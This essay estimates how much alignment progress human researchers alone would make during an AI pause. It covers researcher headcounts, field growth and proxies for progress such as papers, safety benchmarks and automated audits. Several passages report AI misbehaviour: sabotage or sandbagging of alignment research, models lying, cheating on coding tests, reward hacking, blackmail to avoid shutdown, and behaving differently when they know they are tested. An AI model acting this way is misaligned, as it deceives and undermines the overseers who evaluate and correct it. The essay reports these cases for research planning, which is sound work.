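# How much alignment progress human researchers alone would make during an AI pause

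## What the human-only baseline is

The human-only baseline is the alignment progress that human researchers would make during an AI pause if AI systems did none of the research. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and it includes checking whether a finished system does so. Some AI developers and research groups want the world to be able to pause, that is, to stop training more capable systems for a while so that this research can catch up.

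Suppose a developer has just finished training a new model. In testing, the model crosses a danger threshold that governments and companies had agreed on, and every leading developer halts training for two years. The new model is still on the developer's servers, and the developer could run thousands of copies of it tomorrow. A committee has to decide whether those copies may do alignment research during the halt, which would mean writing experiment code, running the experiments, interpreting the results and proposing the next ones.

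The model in this story is a frozen model, meaning an AI system whose further training the pause has stopped. A pause is a halt to training AI systems more capable than those that already exist, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Proposals differ on most other details. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI that far exceeds human abilities, proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping current, safe AI applications available. "Plan S", one of the options in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, is a halt of at least a few years. Its variants make the restart depend on different things, such as alignment progress, lie detectors or enhanced human intelligence. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, the developer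 of the Claude models, argues for having the option to pause and says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In this story, the committee adjudicates.

A frozen model can still do harm. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using an existing one, and treats a pause as removing only the first. The committee therefore has a reason to hesitate before pausing, and it needs to know what it would gain by doing so.

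### The subtraction

What the committee gets is a difference. The value of AI assistance is the progress that researchers would make with the AI's help minus the progress they would make without it over the same months:

value of AI assistance = progress with AI − human-only baseline

In an example with invented numbers, 100 units of progress are needed before training can safely resume, and a short trial convinces the committee that teams using the frozen model would make 60 units of progress in two years. The model might also sabotage the research or quietly hold back its best work. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats both as serious ways for automated alignment research to fail. The committee decides to take this risk only for a gain of at least 20 units.

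| Human-only baseline | Progress with the frozen model | What the model adds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 60 units | 10 units | Refuse |
| 10 units | 60 units | 50 units | Allow |

The trial result and the risk are the same in both rows, so the answer reverses only because the estimate of what people would have done by themselves is different.

The example works this way because the committee knows the assisted total. It might instead know the AI speed-up, which is how many times faster research goes with AI help. A speed-up of three raises a baseline of 10 units to 30, a gain of 20, and a baseline of 30 to 90, a gain of 60. In this case a higher baseline makes the AI more valuable, because there is more human work to accelerate. That stops being true once people can nearly finish alone. With a baseline of 90, the AI can add only the last 10 units, and its main benefit is that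 the work ends after about nine months instead of running past the two years. A committee told that the baseline is high should therefore ask whether the speaker is holding the assisted total or the speed-up fixed.

A third possibility is that the AI adds the same amount of research whatever the humans do. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum essay, contrasts this additive model with a multiplicative one, in which people increasingly direct and judge the work of AI "grad students", and their own understanding limits how much good work they can get out. If the multiplicative model is right, the subtraction still gives the correct gain, but it divides the credit poorly, because part of what the AI adds depends on knowledge that people built up earlier. A reply to the essay argues that supervising a research topic will soon be less of a bottleneck than making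 powerful models safe enough to use at all. On that view, methods for monitoring AI help more than human expertise in any one topic.

### What counts as human-only

The phrase has at least three readings, and they can give very different baselines.

On the *no-AI* reading, no AI system does any part of the research. People write the code, design and run the experiments, analyse the results and write them up. They may still study AI systems, including the frozen model, because only AI labour is banned. Carlsmith's "humans-only path" is similar. It means working out how to build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) with human labour alone.

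The *older-tools* reading lets researchers use AI systems from before some cut-off date, such as the coding assistants of two years earlier. A committee might choose this reading if it trusts models that have been widely used for a while and have shown little sign of being able to deceive anyone.

On the *all-but-the-frozen-model* reading, researchers may use any AI except the model that triggered the pause, so they keep the developer's previous release and the products its rivals sell. This is probably what would happen if a committee barred one model and did nothing else. A pause on MIRI's terms would keep current applications available, so researchers could also still use many AI tools unless a separate rule barred them from doing so.

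Two members of the committee could agree on every fact and still report gains that differ by more than a factor of two, because they used different baselines. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, as with no AI models. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because other research has found that developers can overestimate such gains. The estimates were also of output, which is easier to increase than progress. But suppose the fourfold figure is right and applies to everything else on the market, two-year-old tools would double the speed of research, and the frozen model would multiply it by six. Each year, the frozen model would then add the equivalent of five years of unaided human work over the no-AI baseline, four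 over the older tools, and two over everything else on the market.

From here on, "human-only" means without AI research labour unless otherwise noted. This meaning is the default partly because its baseline stays fixed. The other two baselines change with every model release, and anyone who wants them can multiply the no-AI figure by the speed-up from the permitted tools. The other reason is that research records from before 2025 come fairly close to showing people working alone, while more recent records don't. Until February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, but by May 2026 it wrote more than 80%.

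The no-AI reading is less realistic. A committee that controls only the frozen model ultimately needs the figure for researchers who can use any AI except that model. A strict ban on AI labour also might not return researchers to their old speed immediately. One Anthropic employee reported having written no code personally for about five months. People who have worked like that for a year or two would need time to regain their old habits, so a baseline built from past records could be too high for the first months of a real ban.

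### People, effort, progress and risk

"Two more years of alignment research" can refer to calendar time, effort or progress. A pause agreement sets the calendar time. Researcher-years measure effort, and one researcher-year is one person working full time on research for one year. Two people working half time for a year supply one researcher-year between them, and together they count as one full-time equivalent (FTE). The committee cares about progress, meaning how far the field has moved towards AI systems that people can rely on to do what they intend.

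The same number of researcher-years can cover different lengths of calendar time. Five hundred people working for four years supply 2,000 researcher-years, and so do 2,000 people working for one year. The smaller group has time to run an experiment, think about the result and design a better one, several times over. The larger group can try more ideas at once, but it can't use next year's findings this year, and some of its members will duplicate each other's work. The two groups may therefore make different amounts of progress. In a growing field, the next two calendar years also contain more researcher-years than the last two did, so "as much progress again as in the past two years" could be too low a guess even if each researcher-year now yields a little less.

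Estimating the baseline requires estimating how much effort a given number of researchers puts in, how much progress that effort produces, and how much that progress reduces risk. A headcount overstates effort if many of those counted also teach, manage or do other work. Effort produces little progress if the problems are very hard or if everyone works on the same few. Progress reduces risk only if developers adopt the results and the methods still work on stronger models.

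Gan's model shows how much can depend on the final step, from safety research to lower risk. It measures safety knowledge in units that each halve the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In the paper's main scenario, the strongest model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take at least about 17 months if a lab put all its computing power into safety research. If the research were half as productive, the same protection would take about 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for all of development. These figures don't transfer to a field of human researchers, because the inputs are computing power and one forecasting group's judgments. But human research faces the same difficulty, because nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety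 research removes. Gan treats that as the central unknown for any rule about slowing AI down.

### Who would do the work in a pause

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether human-only work would account for much of the alignment progress made during a pause or almost none of it. The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa argued in 2025 that good management would matter much more than the length of a pause. If a government imposed a pause late, Kwa would rather have one year with someone like Buck Shlegeris, a researcher known for work on controlling untrusted AI systems, in charge than three years under an average head of an AI lab. This is because Kwa expects AIs to do most of the safety research, at a speed that depends mainly on how capable a model the managers dare to trust and how well people can understand the findings. Kwa expects good management to make more than a tenfold difference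 to the rate of progress, and thinks that making a pause ten times longer would take immense political effort.

Kwa illustrated the trade-off with three models, each faster and more dangerous than the last. The speed-ups and yearly risks below are Kwa's guesses at what such a situation might look like. The last two columns apply them to work that would take human researchers 40 years.

| Model | Speed-up | Existential risk per year | Time needed | Total risk |
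|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
| Agent-3 | 20 times | 1.0% | 2 years | 2% |
| Agent-4 | 40 times | 5.0% | 1 year | 5% |

With speed-ups like these, unaided people would contribute at most a tenth of the total, so the committee would give up nearly all the research if it refused the frozen model. But by the same numbers, the length of the pause matters more than Kwa suggests. In a four-year pause, the managers can finish the work with Agent-2 at less than a sixth of the risk of a one-year pause that relies on Agent-4. Research that is very slow to begin with may also still be slow after a tenfold speed-up. Kwa listed several ways the argument could fail. One is that humans might have to do the safety research themselves, because its results are harder to verify than those of other AI research.

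*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a plan for a cautious leading AI company, includes the argument that the later developers slow down, the more their models can speed up safety work. In an early pause, then, the frozen model adds less and the human share of total progress is larger. Carlsmith says that asking how hard alignment would be for humans alone was the wrong question, because building AIs that match top human alignment researchers looks easier than solving the whole problem directly. He may well be right about the problem as a whole, but a committee deciding whether to grant one permission still needs to know what would happen if it refused.

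Others expect a pause to change the human workforce most. A commenter on *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, a post about how a company might prepare to pause, predicted that a pause of several years would bring in an enormous number of people, partly because whoever made the frozen systems safe could unlock their economic value. If so, today's headcount is a poor guide to the baseline, though some researchers expect human work to stall without new models to study. Someone replied that a pause would by default be fragile and would not last several years, and that it isn't obvious how outsiders could get the latest models for safety work without also using them to advance capabilities. The length of the pause matters a lot because someone who needs a year of training before doing useful research would add nothing to a one-year pause but nine years of work to a ten-year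 one.

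## How many people do alignment research, and how fast the number grows

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so any estimate of how many people could work on the problem during a pause has to rely on lists that individuals have compiled, mostly from staff pages and LinkedIn. The most detailed list includes about 600 people for 2025. It almost certainly misses some, and a broader definition of alignment researcher would give two or three times as many.

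### The 2022 and 2025 counts

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on technical AI safety, twice the 300 in a 2022 count. Another 500 FTEs work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical questions.

McAleese noted the year each organisation doing technical work opened and guessed its current staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. In 2025, 67 of them were active, with 604 full-time-equivalent staff between them. The largest entry is the British government's AI Security Institute with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40 and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, with 31. Google DeepMind has 30 and OpenAI has 15.

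Technical AI safety is a wider category than alignment research. The table includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train and host other researchers. It also includes 21 people at AI security groups and five forecasters at Epoch AI. Without these 74 people, the total is 530.

The table probably undercounts researchers by more than it overcounts them. When a commenter was surprised at the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, McAleese explained that the table covers only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Many other employees may work on safety some of the time. The table includes about fifteen university groups but leaves out machine learning professors who spend one day a week on alignment. McAleese suspected, in a comment on *What happened to the only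 400 people work in AI safety*, that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations connected with effective altruism, the movement that has supplied much of the field's early staff.

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) gives some support to the 2022 figure. It estimated a total of 400 people, three quarters of them in technical research, which also makes 300. But its 90% confidence interval for the total ran from 200 to 1,000, so the match could easily be luck.

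One commenter used revisions to McAleese's figures to estimate how many people they leave out. The 2022 data showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 data showed more than 100 for the same year. If every update adds people who had already been in the field for years, the latest figure is probably too low as well. The commenter estimated that the true number is 50 to 100% higher, which would put the 2025 total between 900 and 1,200.

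McAleese's reply weakens this argument. Some of the change came from adding organisations to the list, but some came from a new method. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation had grown steadily to its current size. The 2025 version uses each organisation's current size for every year since it opened, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The part of the revision that comes from the new method is not evidence that the original count missed people. The revision for 2022 itself is much smaller, from 300 people in the original count to 386 at the organisations in the new table that existed that year.

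A better reason to think the list is too short comes from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Nearly 1,000 people who took its courses now have full-time AI safety jobs, according to 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*. McAleese's total for the whole field, technical and non-technical, is 1,100. It's hard to believe that nine in ten people in the field took a BlueDot course. Either the field is considerably bigger than 1,100, or BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese would leave out.

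### Safety staff at the AI companies

The companies themselves publish no figures. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in Mint (*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*) that she had asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to count their safety staff. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. McAleese's total for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic was only 85.

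Most of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. Glass.ai counted people who work on security or on keeping chatbots from harming users' mental health, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who hunt for bugs for a reward. Few of them would be doing alignment research. Still, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low, and Anthropic said that safety work is part of what all its key teams do.

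Safety work has moved out of separate teams, though the companies have an obvious interest in saying so. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that one team at Google DeepMind had done much of the work on severe risks from frontier models in 2024, and that this work had since spread across a huge number of teams at Google. 苗 (2026) reported in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, that the six members of OpenAI's Mission Alignment group moved to research and product teams in February 2026. Someone who counts researchers by team name would miss all six, whether or not they still do the same work.

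Including post-training teams would change the total even more, nearly doubling McAleese's count. These teams adjust a model that has already learned from a huge body of text so that it behaves as its developer wants. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists this work as "iterative alignment" and estimates that more than 500 FTEs do it "in some sense". The same review estimates that safety teams make up under 5% of staff at the company with the largest share and under 1% at the company with the smallest.

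A lot of post-training fits the definition of alignment research, since it makes models do what people intend. But much of it makes current products more helpful, and the committee needs research that will still work on more capable models. It would be reasonable to count some fraction of the people who work on post-training, but nobody has a good estimate of how large that fraction is.

Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, estimated that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. This count includes policy and other non-technical work.

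| Source | Date | Who counts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 2022 | Technical AI safety | 300 |
| Hilton | January 2023 | Direct work on existential risk from AI | 400 |
| McAleese | 2025 | Technical AI safety | 604 |
| McAleese | 2025 | Technical and non-technical AI safety | 1,100 |
| Arb Research | 2025 | Iterative alignment, mostly in post-training teams | Over 500 |
| Qureshi | February 2026 | Anyone focused on the most important challenges from AI | A few thousand |
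| Mint | March 2026 | Safety staff at four companies, broadly defined | 373 |

### How fast the field grows

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals and got growth of 21% a year. This is probably too low, because the model assumes each organisation was always its present size, which inflates the early totals. One commenter remembered at most 30 people doing this research in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and gave the same explanation.

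Because of the same shortcut, the table leaves out all hiring by organisations that already existed. Its total rises from 386 in 2022 to 604 in 2025, or 16% a year, and the entire increase comes from organisations that opened after 2022. The table lists 40 safety researchers at Anthropic in 2021, the year it opened, and still lists 40 in 2025.

Comparing the two counts directly gives a higher growth rate: 26% a year, from 300 to 600 in three years. That could be slightly too high, because the second list includes organisations that the first one missed.

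McAleese's 2022 model used a growth rate of 28% a year and predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. The actual count was a quarter higher, mainly because the model's curve started too low and probably not because growth sped up. At 28% a year, a curve that reaches 484 in 2025 passes through about 230 in 2022, but McAleese had counted 300 people that year.

Estimates that cover a longer period show faster growth. According to 80,000 Hours, the field, including policy work, grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. That is an increase of 3,000%, or about 54% a year, but a field of a few dozen people can double when two or three organisations open. For the next few years, 25% a year is a more sensible assumption. At that rate the field doubles about every three years, and McAleese's 2025 count of 604 grows to roughly 800 by the end of 2026. If the true number in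 2025 was 50 to 100% higher than that count, the 2026 figure is 1,200 to 1,600.

Capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful, seems to be growing faster. A commenter on McAleese's count put its growth at 30 to 40% a year. The commenter compared this with the 21% for safety, so the true gap may be smaller, but 80,000 Hours also says that the AI industry is outgrowing the safety field in staff and funding. OpenAI planned to almost double its total headcount during 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026). If safety staff made up 3.4% of such a company, as they did across the four companies Glass.ai covered, and their number grew by 25% while the company doubled, their share would fall to about 2.1%.

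### Newcomers and the people who supervise them

Many people enter the field through fellowships, which usually last about three months and pair each newcomer with an experienced researcher. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that recruit and support people for AI safety work, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026, along with about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. At 25% annual growth, a field of 800 to 1,600 people adds 200 to 400 a year, so there are five to ten research fellows for each additional researcher.

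Some of those fellows are counted more than once because they attended more than one programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had attended both MATS and SPAR, another programme, and nine who had attended both MATS and AI Safety Camp. Other fellows start a PhD or go into policy. Fellows also do research while they train. If all 2,000 worked full time for ten weeks, they would supply nearly 400 researcher-years, but the real figure is lower because some programmes are part-time.

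Alignment research programmes reject most applicants. MATS, one of the largest, offered places to 126 of the 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, typically accepts around 3%. Cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists acceptance rates of about 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship, which drew more than 2,000 applications, and closer to 20% for part-time remote programmes.

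A low acceptance rate could mean that few applicants are good enough, or that there are too few places. The MATS figures give some evidence of both. After a language model scored the applications, 804 people reached the stage where mentors chose whom they wanted, and the mentors ranked only 189. Of those, 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. So MATS could have made the cohort 50% larger by taking only people whom mentors had ranked. To grow much beyond that, it would have had to accept people the mentors had passed over, or reconsider the 1,187 removed by the scoring. No mentor had reviewed those 1,187 applicants, so some of them may have been good.

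Mentors are scarce too. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. If those mentors all did technical research, this one programme would be using an eighth of a field of 800, and MATS (2026) is moving to three fellowships a year. 80,000 Hours says the field has many people early in their careers and few experienced managers, and that experienced staff sometimes have to manage others even if it isn't their strength. Supervising takes time away from their own research. Google DeepMind's safety team, which has frontier models and a lot of computing power, said in a hiring post that people were by far its biggest resource bottleneck.

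Some newer programmes aim at experienced people instead. MATS now offers residencies of six months to two years, at $155,000 to $285,000 a year, for researchers with their own agendas. It takes at most 30 residents a year. Anthropic has opened a shorter residency for established technical leaders. These programmes take few people compared with the 2,000 research fellows, but a single good research lead could make several of those fellows useful.

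### What a pause would do to the number

Growth of 25% a year may not continue once AI training stops. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the field's growth to the surge of interest in AI that followed large language models, and part to deliberate recruiting. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific recruiting or training project as one of the most important factors in their decision to join. Recruiting could continue during a pause. Public interest might jump when the pause begins, especially if it follows an alarming test, and then fade if AI systems stay the same for several years.

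The obvious source of more researchers is the AI companies' own capabilities staff. The four companies in Glass.ai's data have about 10,600 employees outside safety. If one in ten moved to alignment research, they would add over 1,000 people, more than doubling a field of 800. Many of the 10,600 work in sales, law or operations, so the move would take a much larger share of the researchers and engineers, who already know how to train models and run large experiments. Newcomers take a long time to learn those skills.

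In the forum discussion of how a company might prepare to pause, commenters disagreed about whether people at frontier labs would be good at alignment research. One argued that they would be best placed to make progress on urgent alignment problems, because they have the talent, the expertise and a few months' head start with the most capable models. Another thought the labs would be among the worst places for safety research in a pause, because their staff would be the most attached to building powerful AI and would stand to become rich if scaling resumed. This commenter thought many of them should leave and do the research elsewhere. If the second commenter is right, the people who switch will be more useful in new organisations, but those take time to build and need managers, who are already in short supply in the field.

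Companies may also want their staff to do commercial work instead. They could still sell their existing models during a pause on training, so an engineer who can no longer train a larger model might work on making the current one cheaper to run. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that a company able to survive a pause of several years might have to fire three quarters of its staff and earn its income by running existing models for customers. Layoffs on that scale would free many people for alignment research, but they would need someone to pay their salaries.

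Funding for alignment research could rise or fall during a pause. AI companies pay for their own safety teams and for nearly all post-training work, and those jobs would be at risk if investors lost interest. On the other hand, 80,000 Hours notes that AI firms can pay employees millions of dollars to speed up progress, which safety organisations can't match. A pause would remove much of the reason for such salaries. A government that had stopped AI training might well fund research too, since the results would help it decide when to lift the pause.

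A field of several thousand researchers would not be unusual for a large technical project with enough money. A comment under McAleese's count compared AI safety with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had about 2,000. These figures are rough because they came from ChatGPT with web search. The genome project also ran for 13 years, and the vaccine makers could build on decades of earlier research.

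New researchers would take a while to join the field. Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that hiring for Google DeepMind's safety team usually takes at least a couple of months. Entering through a fellowship takes much longer. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort on September 6, 2026, and the cohort starts on January 19, 2027. The programme lasts 12 weeks, and fellows can extend it by six to 12 months. Someone who applied on the last day and took an extension would finish between October 2027 and April 2028, 13 to 19 months after applying. If a two-year pause had begun on the application deadline, five to 11 months of it would remain, though the fellow would already have done some research with a mentor's help.

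### Headcount and quality

A headcount treats a new fellow and the leader of a research team as the same amount of labour. 80,000 Hours describes talent as heavy-tailed, meaning the top performers are considerably more productive than their peers. According to Olson's column, roughly a dozen people at Google DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that led to a Nobel Prize, and one person was the main author of the long document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

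During a pause, the number of researchers could rise much faster than the amount of useful work. In an example with invented weights, a two-year pause starts with 1,000 experienced researchers, whose average output counts as 1. A newcomer who joins during the pause counts as a third, because newcomers need training and take up mentors' time. A capabilities researcher who switches to alignment counts as a half.

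| After two years | Headcount | Weighted headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The field grows by 25% a year | 1,560 | 1,190 |
| The field grows by 25% a year and 1,000 capabilities researchers switch | 2,560 | 1,690 |

In the last row, the headcount grows by 156% and the weighted headcount by 69%. Neither figure accounts for people getting in each other's way. The weights could be too high or too low. A handful of exceptional people from capabilities research might contribute more than all the other switchers combined. If experienced researchers spent most of the pause supervising, a newcomer's weight could be close to zero in the first year and well above a third later.

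The weights also depend on whether researchers may use AI, because people who are used to it would be slower under a strict ban. Recent recruits might slow down the most. Google DeepMind's safety team allows coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) in all its engineering interviews, and it expects most candidates who don't use them to fail.

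## What could count as a measure of alignment progress

The committee can work out from a headcount how much effort a pause would contain. To estimate how much progress that effort would produce, it needs a unit of progress, and alignment researchers haven't agreed on one. A vaccine developer can count infections among people who did and didn't get the vaccine. Alignment researchers have nothing comparable to count, because they are trying to lower the risk from systems that nobody has built yet. Gan's unit, a halving of the monthly risk, would be ideal, but nobody can observe that risk.

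Everyone therefore relies on proxies, countable things that stand in for alignment progress. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that even an existing model could encounter more situations than its developer can test, so the company tests a limited set and studies how well the results carry over to other situations.

A proxy is useful for the human-only baseline only if it meets two conditions. First, it shouldn't rise merely because models become more capable. A pause would stop that part of the rise, so a baseline estimated from past growth would be too high. Second, it must be able to improve while models are frozen, or it will show no progress during a pause however well the research goes.

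### Papers

Papers are the easiest proxy to count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a forum post, used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The safety workforce grew much more slowly. At 25% a year, it would have grown almost fivefold in those seven years, while the share of papers grew about 25-fold. Probably many researchers who don't consider themselves part of the safety field now write papers that a classifier labels as safety. Some of that work will be useful, but the growth in share doesn't mean that alignment advanced 25 times as fast in 2026 as in 2019.

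The count also depends heavily on the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, wrote its own because no authoritative one exists. In 2024 ETO put safety at 2% of all AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The newer figures in ETO's *AI safety* include 646 English-language articles from Carnegie Mellon University alone between 2019 and 2024, which is more than a quarter of the forum post's worldwide total for three conferences over eight years.

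Weighting papers by citations also changes the result. In ETO's data, Tsinghua University published 588 safety articles, 30% more than the 452 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). But MIT's articles averaged 73.5 citations and Tsinghua's 56.5, so each university has a total of about 33,000. *TastyBench*, a project on measuring research judgement, uses how quickly a paper collects citations as a sign of how much it helped other researchers. By the end of a two-year pause, though, papers from the second year would have had little time to collect citations.

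Paper counts rise indirectly with capabilities, because stronger models draw people into the field, give them new behaviour to write about and help them write it up. Researchers could also keep publishing throughout a pause even if they had stopped learning anything important. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which counts the companies' publications, describes its count as accurate but with a dubious connection to what matters.

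### Benchmark scores

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score for a property such as honesty or resistance to misuse. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether such scores measure anything besides general ability.

They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics and common sense, and put them on a common scale. Each model's capabilities score was the weighted sum of its test scores, with the weights chosen so that the models differed as much as possible (the first principal component). This score captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse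 of the other.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts, as a test bed for supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
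| Human jailbreaks | Resists human-written tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at about 0.8. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general ability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

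Benchmarks can make an estimate of the baseline too high or too low. Anyone who measured past progress with TruthfulQA would credit safety researchers with gains that came from bigger models. On the sycophancy benchmark, more capable models did worse, so growing capabilities could have hidden the effect of good work on sycophancy by cancelling it out.

The Brier score shows how the mix-up happens. Researchers use it to measure calibration, meaning whether a model that claims 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. With c for the model's stated confidence and P for how often it is right at that confidence, and both terms averaged over its answers:

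Brier score = average of (P − c)² + average of P(1 − P)

A lower Brier score is better. The first term is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the improvement comes entirely from accuracy. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and the calibration error alone.

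The Brier score works much better for comparing methods on a single model. Researchers have tried to make it standard to hold the model constant, but Ren and colleagues say that such norms have been weak because later work can easily ignore them. A pause would enforce this norm. If a frozen model's score improved, a larger training run could not be the cause, though someone might still have made the model more accurate in other ways, such as by giving it a search tool. Benchmarks are therefore more trustworthy for measuring progress during a pause than for estimating it beforehand.

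Developers and outside groups have built many more safety benchmarks since 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes this growth but finds that progress on responsible AI is uneven and slower than the spread of AI. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives reward-hacking rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of the best scorers are also among the most capable models, so capabilities may explain part of the difference in scores. Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities,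 which would show how much of the difference they explain.

These scores could change during a pause, but the changes would be hard to compare. In Gray Swan's test of malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads, attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against an open NVIDIA model 94.3% of the time. A method that halved both rates would lower the NVIDIA model's by about 47 percentage points and Gemini's by about one. Whether that counts as a lot of progress depends on which model the committee has frozen.

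### Misbehaviour in released models

Developers also compare how badly successive models behave. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026), who leads alignment science at Anthropic, calls automated auditing the best alignment metric so far, though a very imperfect one. In an audit, an AI agent tries to get the model to behave badly, for example by having it run a shop on the dark web, and a separate AI judge scores the result.

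By this measure, Anthropic's Claude models improved a lot during 2025. Sonnet 4.5 in September did much better than the two models released in May, and Opus 4.5 in November did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Capabilities alone don't explain this, because several capable earlier models behaved worse. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests. Leike credits simple changes to training. For example, some extra training data and prompts nearly eliminated behaviors like blackmailing people to avoid shutdown. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak also saw alignment improving with capabilities on several measures, but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes.

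The results from 2026 are more mixed. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that the company's Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. It was Anthropic's most aligned model so far, but the company thought its failures could be the most dangerous. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains that this is because people give a more capable model more important work and watch it less closely.

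In September, measured behaviour and estimated risk moved in opposite directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Opus 5 but less than in Mythos 5, the previous model of its class. But Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with keeping the rating at "low" for the next version but described such judgements as "a function of vibes".

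Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which makes the rates harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz takes the unchanged scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. But tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. In an OpenAI study, models that reasoned a lot about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still somewhat informative. Barak warns that if models began to scheme against their developers, their alignment would be hard even to measure.

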